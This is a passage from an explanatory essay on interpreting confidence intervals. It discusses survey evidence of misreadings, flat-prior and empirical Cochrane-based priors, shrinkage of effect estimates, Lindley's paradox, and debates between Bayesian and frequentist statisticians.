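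This shows that 95% isn't the only long-run figure that applies to the interval. But Miller and Ulrich's reading applies only when we have no other basis for judging the claim, and someone who has learned the true standard deviation does have one. Morey and colleagues reply that even without knowing the true standard deviation, anyone can pick a cutoff in advance and call an interval "wide" if the sample standard deviation is above it. Wide intervals contain the mean more than 95% of the time, whatever the cutoff, although the excess may be tiny.

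The answers are stronger evidence against Miller and Ulrich. On their reading, someone who understood confidence intervals would accept the first five statements and reject the sixth. Only 7 of the 151 more advanced respondents did so. The fourth statement, that the mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4, implies the first, that it has at least a 95% probability of being above 0. Yet only 51% of the more advanced respondents who accepted the fourth statement also accepted the first.

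A Bayesian with a flat prior would also accept the first five statements and reject the sixth. Many researchers accept the sentence such a Bayesian would accept but don't draw the conclusions that follow from it, so the survey doesn't show that researchers consistently treat confidence intervals as flat-prior credible intervals.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, raised a different objection, that when every statement is false and respondents must answer all of them, a guess looks the same as a mistaken belief. They repeated the survey in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, and added two statements they considered correct. One was that the claim that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 95% probability of being true. The other was that the data are compatible with a mean in that range.

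The first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements about equally often, roughly 65% of the time, as you would expect if they were guessing. The master's students leaned somewhat more towards the correct ones. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana then asked the master's students which answers they would rather have left blank. Of the 144 who replied, 18 would have left all eight blank and only 15 stood by every answer.

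This is good evidence that the original survey confused ignorance with misunderstanding, but weaker evidence that the master's students understood intervals. Even after removing answers that students said were guesses, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found no noticeable difference between individual correct and incorrect statements. Neyman would have rejected both their first correct statement and the fourth statement of the original survey, which are hard to tell apart because the claim is true exactly when the mean is in the interval.

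Readers can also mistake the interval for a forecast of the next study's result. *On variation and uncertainty* reports that a repeat of a study gives an average inside the original 95% interval about 83% of the time. Both averages contain error, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is only 1.39 standard deviations of that difference.

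### Comparing the flat prior with medical trials

Someone who says a computed interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value may be breaking Neyman's rules but still be roughly right. One way to check is to see how often such statements would be true across a large group of real studies.

Suppose an estimate is 1.96 standard errors above 0, so its two-sided p-value is 0.05. By the identity for one-sided p-values, a flat prior gives a 97.5% probability that the true effect is positive. We can't count how often this is correct, because we never learn the true effects. But van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, showed that we can work out how the true effects are distributed from the estimates alone.

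They collected the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical evidence. For each trial they divided the estimate by its standard error to get z. This is the true effect in standard errors, called the signal-to-noise ratio, plus a normal error with variance 1:

z = θ/s + error.

The error is independent of the ratio, so the variance of z is the variance of the ratio plus 1. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn described the distribution of z as a mixture of four normal curves centred on 0. Subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve gives the distribution of the ratio. For example, one curve has a standard deviation of 2.40, so the corresponding curve for the ratio has a standard deviation of √(2.40² − 1) = 2.18.

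In half of the trials, the true effect was smaller than 0.84 standard errors. Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of a significant result, called its power, if the treatment works as well as they hope. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors. The median power for the actual effects was only 13%. Many treatments work less well than people hope, so this low power doesn't mean that the researchers calculated their sample sizes wrongly.

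van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, applied the same method to 45,955 studies from the database and compared the results with those from a flat prior. In the table, "repeat" means that an identical second study would be significant in the same direction.

| Two-sided p-value | Sign correct, flat prior | Sign correct, Cochrane | Repeat, flat prior | Repeat, Cochrane |
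|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 69% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 41% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 93% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.005 | nearly 100% | 99% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 83% | 64% |

At a p-value of 0.05, the chance of a wrong sign is 2.5% under the flat prior, but about 7% when estimated from the trials. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a treatment helps or harms. The blog post *Are 2% Sign-Errors in Clinical Trials a Statistical Crisis in Science?* (2024) takes its title from a related figure, the 2% of all significant results that have the wrong sign. This share is so low because many significant results have p-values far below 0.05.

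The flat prior does worse on the size of the effect. van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, analysed 23,551 of the trials. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, they found a 50% chance that the estimate was at least 1.56 times the true effect, and a 25% chance of at least 2.81 times. Under a flat prior, the posterior is centred on the estimate, so the true effect would be larger than the estimate half the time.

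Coverage also changes once we know the p-value:

| Two-sided p-value | Share of trials | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 71% | 97% |
| 0.05 or below | 29% | 89% |

The weighted average is 95%, as the theory requires. But researchers, journals and newspapers pay most attention to significant results, and 95% intervals for those results miss the true value about twice as often as the nominal 5%. The same thing happened to the laboratories in the first example of this kind, which assumed that their true values clustered around 0. Here the trials provide evidence for the clustering.

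The comparison assumes that the estimates are unbiased and normally distributed, and that small effects are more common than large ones. It would also be misleading if researchers had left many disappointing trials unpublished. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the same 23,551 results with a method that allows for selective publication. Its measure of selection equals 1 when there is no selection. All the intervals for this measure included 1 and had upper ends between 2 and 3, which is consistent with limited publication bias.

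The 93% applies to a trial about which we know only that it could have been in the database, but a doctor may also know something that sets the trial apart, such as the disease or the type of drug. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected both Bayesians and frequentists to object to treating a new trial as one more draw from such a broad collection. But the flat prior doesn't account for the disease or the drug either, and it fits medical trials in general much less well than a prior based on the database.

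### The prior behind a 42% rise in earnings

Andrew Gelman goes further and argues that the Bayesian reading of a confidence interval is useful because it shows how implausible the flat prior can be. His example is again the childhood programme, with an estimated 42% rise in adult earnings and an interval of roughly 2% to 82%, which implies a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

A flat prior gives the range from 100% to 200% ten times as much weight as the range from 0% to 10%. Nobody who has studied such programmes believes that. Suppose that someone instead has a normal prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that effects beyond 20% in either direction are unlikely. The posterior mean is a weighted average of 0 and the estimate, with weights proportional to one over each variance:

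(0/10² + 42/20²) / (1/10² + 1/20²) = 8.4.

The 95% credible interval runs from −9% to 26%. A more optimistic prior, centred on 10%, would give a posterior mean of 16%. These priors are open to dispute, but both imply an effect much smaller than 42%.

A frequentist can correctly reply that a confidence interval doesn't assign probabilities to effect sizes, so it doesn't depend on an implausible prior. But Gelman's criticism still applies to a government that budgets for a 42% rise in earnings, because it is acting as if the estimate were as likely to be too low as too high.

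van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, argue that the default flat prior has led to systematic overestimates, which then failed to reappear in later studies. They explain this in frequentist terms. An estimate may be unbiased, but errors in both directions make its size, ignoring the sign, too large on average. The problem gets worse if people notice only significant results. For example, if the true effect is 1 standard error, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 0 to be significant. Only 17% of studies will reach this, and their estimates will be about 2.5 times too large on average.

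The remedy is to shrink the estimate towards 0. For an estimate b with standard error s, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the posterior mean and variance are

b · τ²/(τ² + s²) and s² · τ²/(τ² + s²).

For the 25 readings, b is 2 and s is 1. With τ = 1, both fractions are ½, so the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation √½ ≈ 0.707. The 95% credible interval is 1 ± 1.39, or −0.39 to 2.39. James and Stein chose the amount of shrinkage from the spread of many readings in one study, while van Zwet and Gelman use the spread of results in many earlier studies.

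They estimated priors from 86 replication studies in psychology and from 178 late-stage ("phase 3") drug trials that used a placebo. In each case they fitted a mixture of two normal curves. The following table applies these two priors, along with the Cochrane prior and two simpler ones, to an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that θ is below 0 |
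|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.00 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 2% |
| Phase 3 trials | 1.73 | −0.09 to 3.58 | 3% |
| All Cochrane trials | 1.27 | −0.33 to 3.18 | 7% |
| Psychology replications | 1.19 | −0.37 to 3.41 | 8% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 8% |

The flat-prior reading is close to the truth for phase 3 trials, which are large and expensive and usually follow encouraging earlier results. In psychology, it overstates the effect by a factor of about 1.7. Because the error varies by field, no single correction to the flat prior would work for all of them.

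van Zwet and Gelman also reject the common idea that a wide prior contains little information and a narrow one contains a lot. If someone knows only that a study belongs to the life sciences, the matching prior should describe effects in the life sciences, and these are often small. Widening the collection of studies may therefore make the prior narrower.

However, their priors describe the effect in standard errors, so a larger study gets a narrower prior for the same effect. Like the prior behind the minimax rule, they are hard to interpret as anyone's opinion about θ. This can also cause problems in practice, because with a normal prior whose standard deviation is always 1 standard error, the posterior mean is half the estimate however large the study becomes. A mixture that includes one very wide curve largely avoids this. Under the Cochrane prior, an estimate of 2 standard errors shrinks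 by 36%, but an estimate of 6 shrinks by only about 10%.

### Lindley's paradox

All the priors in the table are continuous, so none gives any probability to an effect of exactly 0. If 0 is a serious possibility, the flat-prior reading can be much further off. In 1957 Lindley described a case where a result is significant at the 5% level but the posterior favours the hypothesis of no effect.

Suppose the estimate is 1.96 with a standard error of 1. A Bayesian gives θ = 0 a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half in a normal curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 10. If θ is 0, the density of the estimate is

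0.399 · exp(−1.96²/2) = 0.0584.

If θ is not 0, the estimate has a normal distribution with variance 10² + 1 = 101. Its density at 1.96 is

(0.399/√101) · exp(−1.96²/202) = 0.0389.

The prior probabilities are equal, so θ = 0 has a posterior probability of 0.0584/(0.0584 + 0.0389), or 60%. The probability that θ is positive is 39%, compared with 97.5% under a flat prior.

This happens because the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability over a wide range of estimates, most of them several standard errors from 0. An estimate 1.96 standard errors from 0 is therefore somewhat surprising under both hypotheses, and more so under the alternative. If the prior's spread were 100 standard errors, the probability that θ is 0 would be 94%. A larger study has the same effect if the estimate stays at 1.96 standard errors. With a hundred times as many readings, the standard error is a tenth as large,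 so a prior that was 10 standard errors wide is now 100 wide.

A flat prior can't be used for the alternative. In the earlier derivation, its arbitrary constant c cancelled because it appeared in both the top and the bottom of Bayes' theorem. Here c would multiply only the density for values other than 0, so it wouldn't cancel, and one could get any answer between 0% and 100% by choosing c.

A narrower alternative weakens the paradox but doesn't remove the disagreement. With a spread of 1 standard error, the probability that θ is 0 falls to 35%, and no normal curve centred on 0 brings it below 32%. Even putting all of the alternative's probability on θ = 1.96 after seeing the data would leave it at 13%. Reading a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance of no effect therefore understates that chance under all of these priors.

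Whether any of this matters depends on whether an effect can be exactly 0. Van Zwet and Goodman quote the statistician John Tukey, who thought that the effects of two treatments always differ "in some decimal place" and that researchers should ask about the direction of the difference instead. The Cochrane data can't really settle this, because effects of 0 and a hundredth of a standard error would produce almost identical results. Tukey's view seems reasonable for most drugs, but it is less convincing for telepathy or a new particle that may not exist.

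### Changing the name, the attitude or the prior

Some statisticians want to rename the confidence interval. *On variation and uncertainty* calls the word "confidence" misleading and suggests "estimation interval" or "testing interval". The best-known alternative is "compatibility interval", which the epidemiologist Sander Greenland has promoted. A 95% compatibility interval contains every value of θ with a p-value above 0.05, so it is the same as the usual interval. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (2026) explains that the term reflects treating a p-value as a measure of how far the data are from what a set of assumptions predicts. If the p-value is small, any of the assumptions may be wrong, not just the value of θ.

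Greenland and Zad Rafi also suggested converting p-values into coin tosses by taking the negative base-2 logarithm. For the 25 readings, θ = 0 has a p-value of 0.046, which converts to 4.5 tosses. If θ were 0, the data would be about as surprising as four or five heads in a row from a fair coin. The result is 1.7 for θ = 1 and 0 for θ = 2. The conversion shows that values near the middle of the interval fit the data better than those near its ends, without giving any of them a probability.

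The new name discourages the claim that θ has a 95% probability of being in the interval. But it gives readers no guidance on what to believe, and "compatible" can also mislead. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana admitted that the word was vague in their own questionnaire. In the lost submarine example, every possible position had the same likelihood, yet some intervals left out most of them. Calling the excluded positions "incompatible with the data" would have badly misled a rescuer.

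Casper Albers, Henk Kiers and Don van Ravenzwaaij were less concerned about this reading in *Credible Confidence* (2018). They compared confidence intervals with credible intervals from standard priors for two of the most common problems in social science, estimating a proportion and estimating a mean. The differences were small, and sometimes smaller than those between two frequentist methods. For the 7 successes in 10 trials, the exact confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93 and the flat-prior interval from 0.39 to 0.89. Wilson's interval, another popular confidence interval, runs from 0.40 to 0.89, which is much closer to the flat-prior interval than to the exact one.

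Ladislas Nalborczyk, Paul-Christian Bürkner and Donald Williams replied in 2019 that this rule of thumb doesn't carry over well to more complex and realistic models. They recommended that researchers who want a Bayesian interpretation report a credible interval. The hundred means are an extreme case in their favour, because the two intervals for the sum of squares didn't overlap.

Hoekstra and colleagues had already rejected the pragmatic view. They argued that it skips the choice of a prior, an essential part of a Bayesian analysis, and that people who misunderstand frequentist methods tend to misuse them. For instance, they may keep checking a p-value and stop the study once it falls below 0.05.

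Their first reason seems more important. Albers and his colleagues showed that confusing the two kinds of interval makes little numerical difference in simple problems. But they compared confidence intervals with credible intervals from standard priors, and the Cochrane results suggest that those priors describe most trials poorly. A researcher who correctly labels 0.04 to 3.96 as a flat-prior credible interval will still overestimate the effect as much as one who misreads a confidence interval.

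Informative priors deal with this directly, so much of the current argument is about where such priors should come from. The blog post *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023) presents the Cochrane results, and its title includes the remark that it is "kind of irresponsible now not to use the information" from thousands of earlier trials. A later post, *Understanding p values* (2024), is more conciliatory. It treats both the usual reading of a p-value, which assumes no effect, and the Cochrane reading, which averages over a population of effects, as valid ways of averaging.

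In March 2025 the statisticians Norm Matloff and Frank Harrell argued on the social network X about priors, an exchange Matloff later pieced together in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (Matloff, 2025). Matloff said that "feelings should have no place in scientific research", especially in medicine, because one doctor's feelings differ from another's and nobody can check them against data. He also saw little point in trying several priors, because if they all give the same answer, the analysis is in effect frequentist, and if they don't, nobody knows which one is right. Harrell answered that the objectivity of frequentist methods is an illusion. He said he favours Bayesian methods because they solve problems and the frequentist alternatives are "deeply flawed", not because Bayesian methods are perfect.

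They disagree less about the Cochrane prior than these remarks suggest. Matloff doesn't object to a prior that comes from earlier data, and would call the resulting analysis frequentist. But someone still has to decide which earlier studies to include. For an estimate of 2, choosing phase 3 trials instead of all Cochrane trials raises the posterior mean from 1.27 to 1.73. Data can inform that choice, but it still requires some of the judgement that Matloff wants to keep out of medical research.

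In its 2010 guidance on medical device trials, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts Bayesian analyses, including those with priors based on earlier studies. But it advises companies to discuss the prior with the agency before the trial starts, and to work out, usually by simulation, how often the design would declare an ineffective device effective. In January 2026 the agency published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for trials of drugs and biological products.
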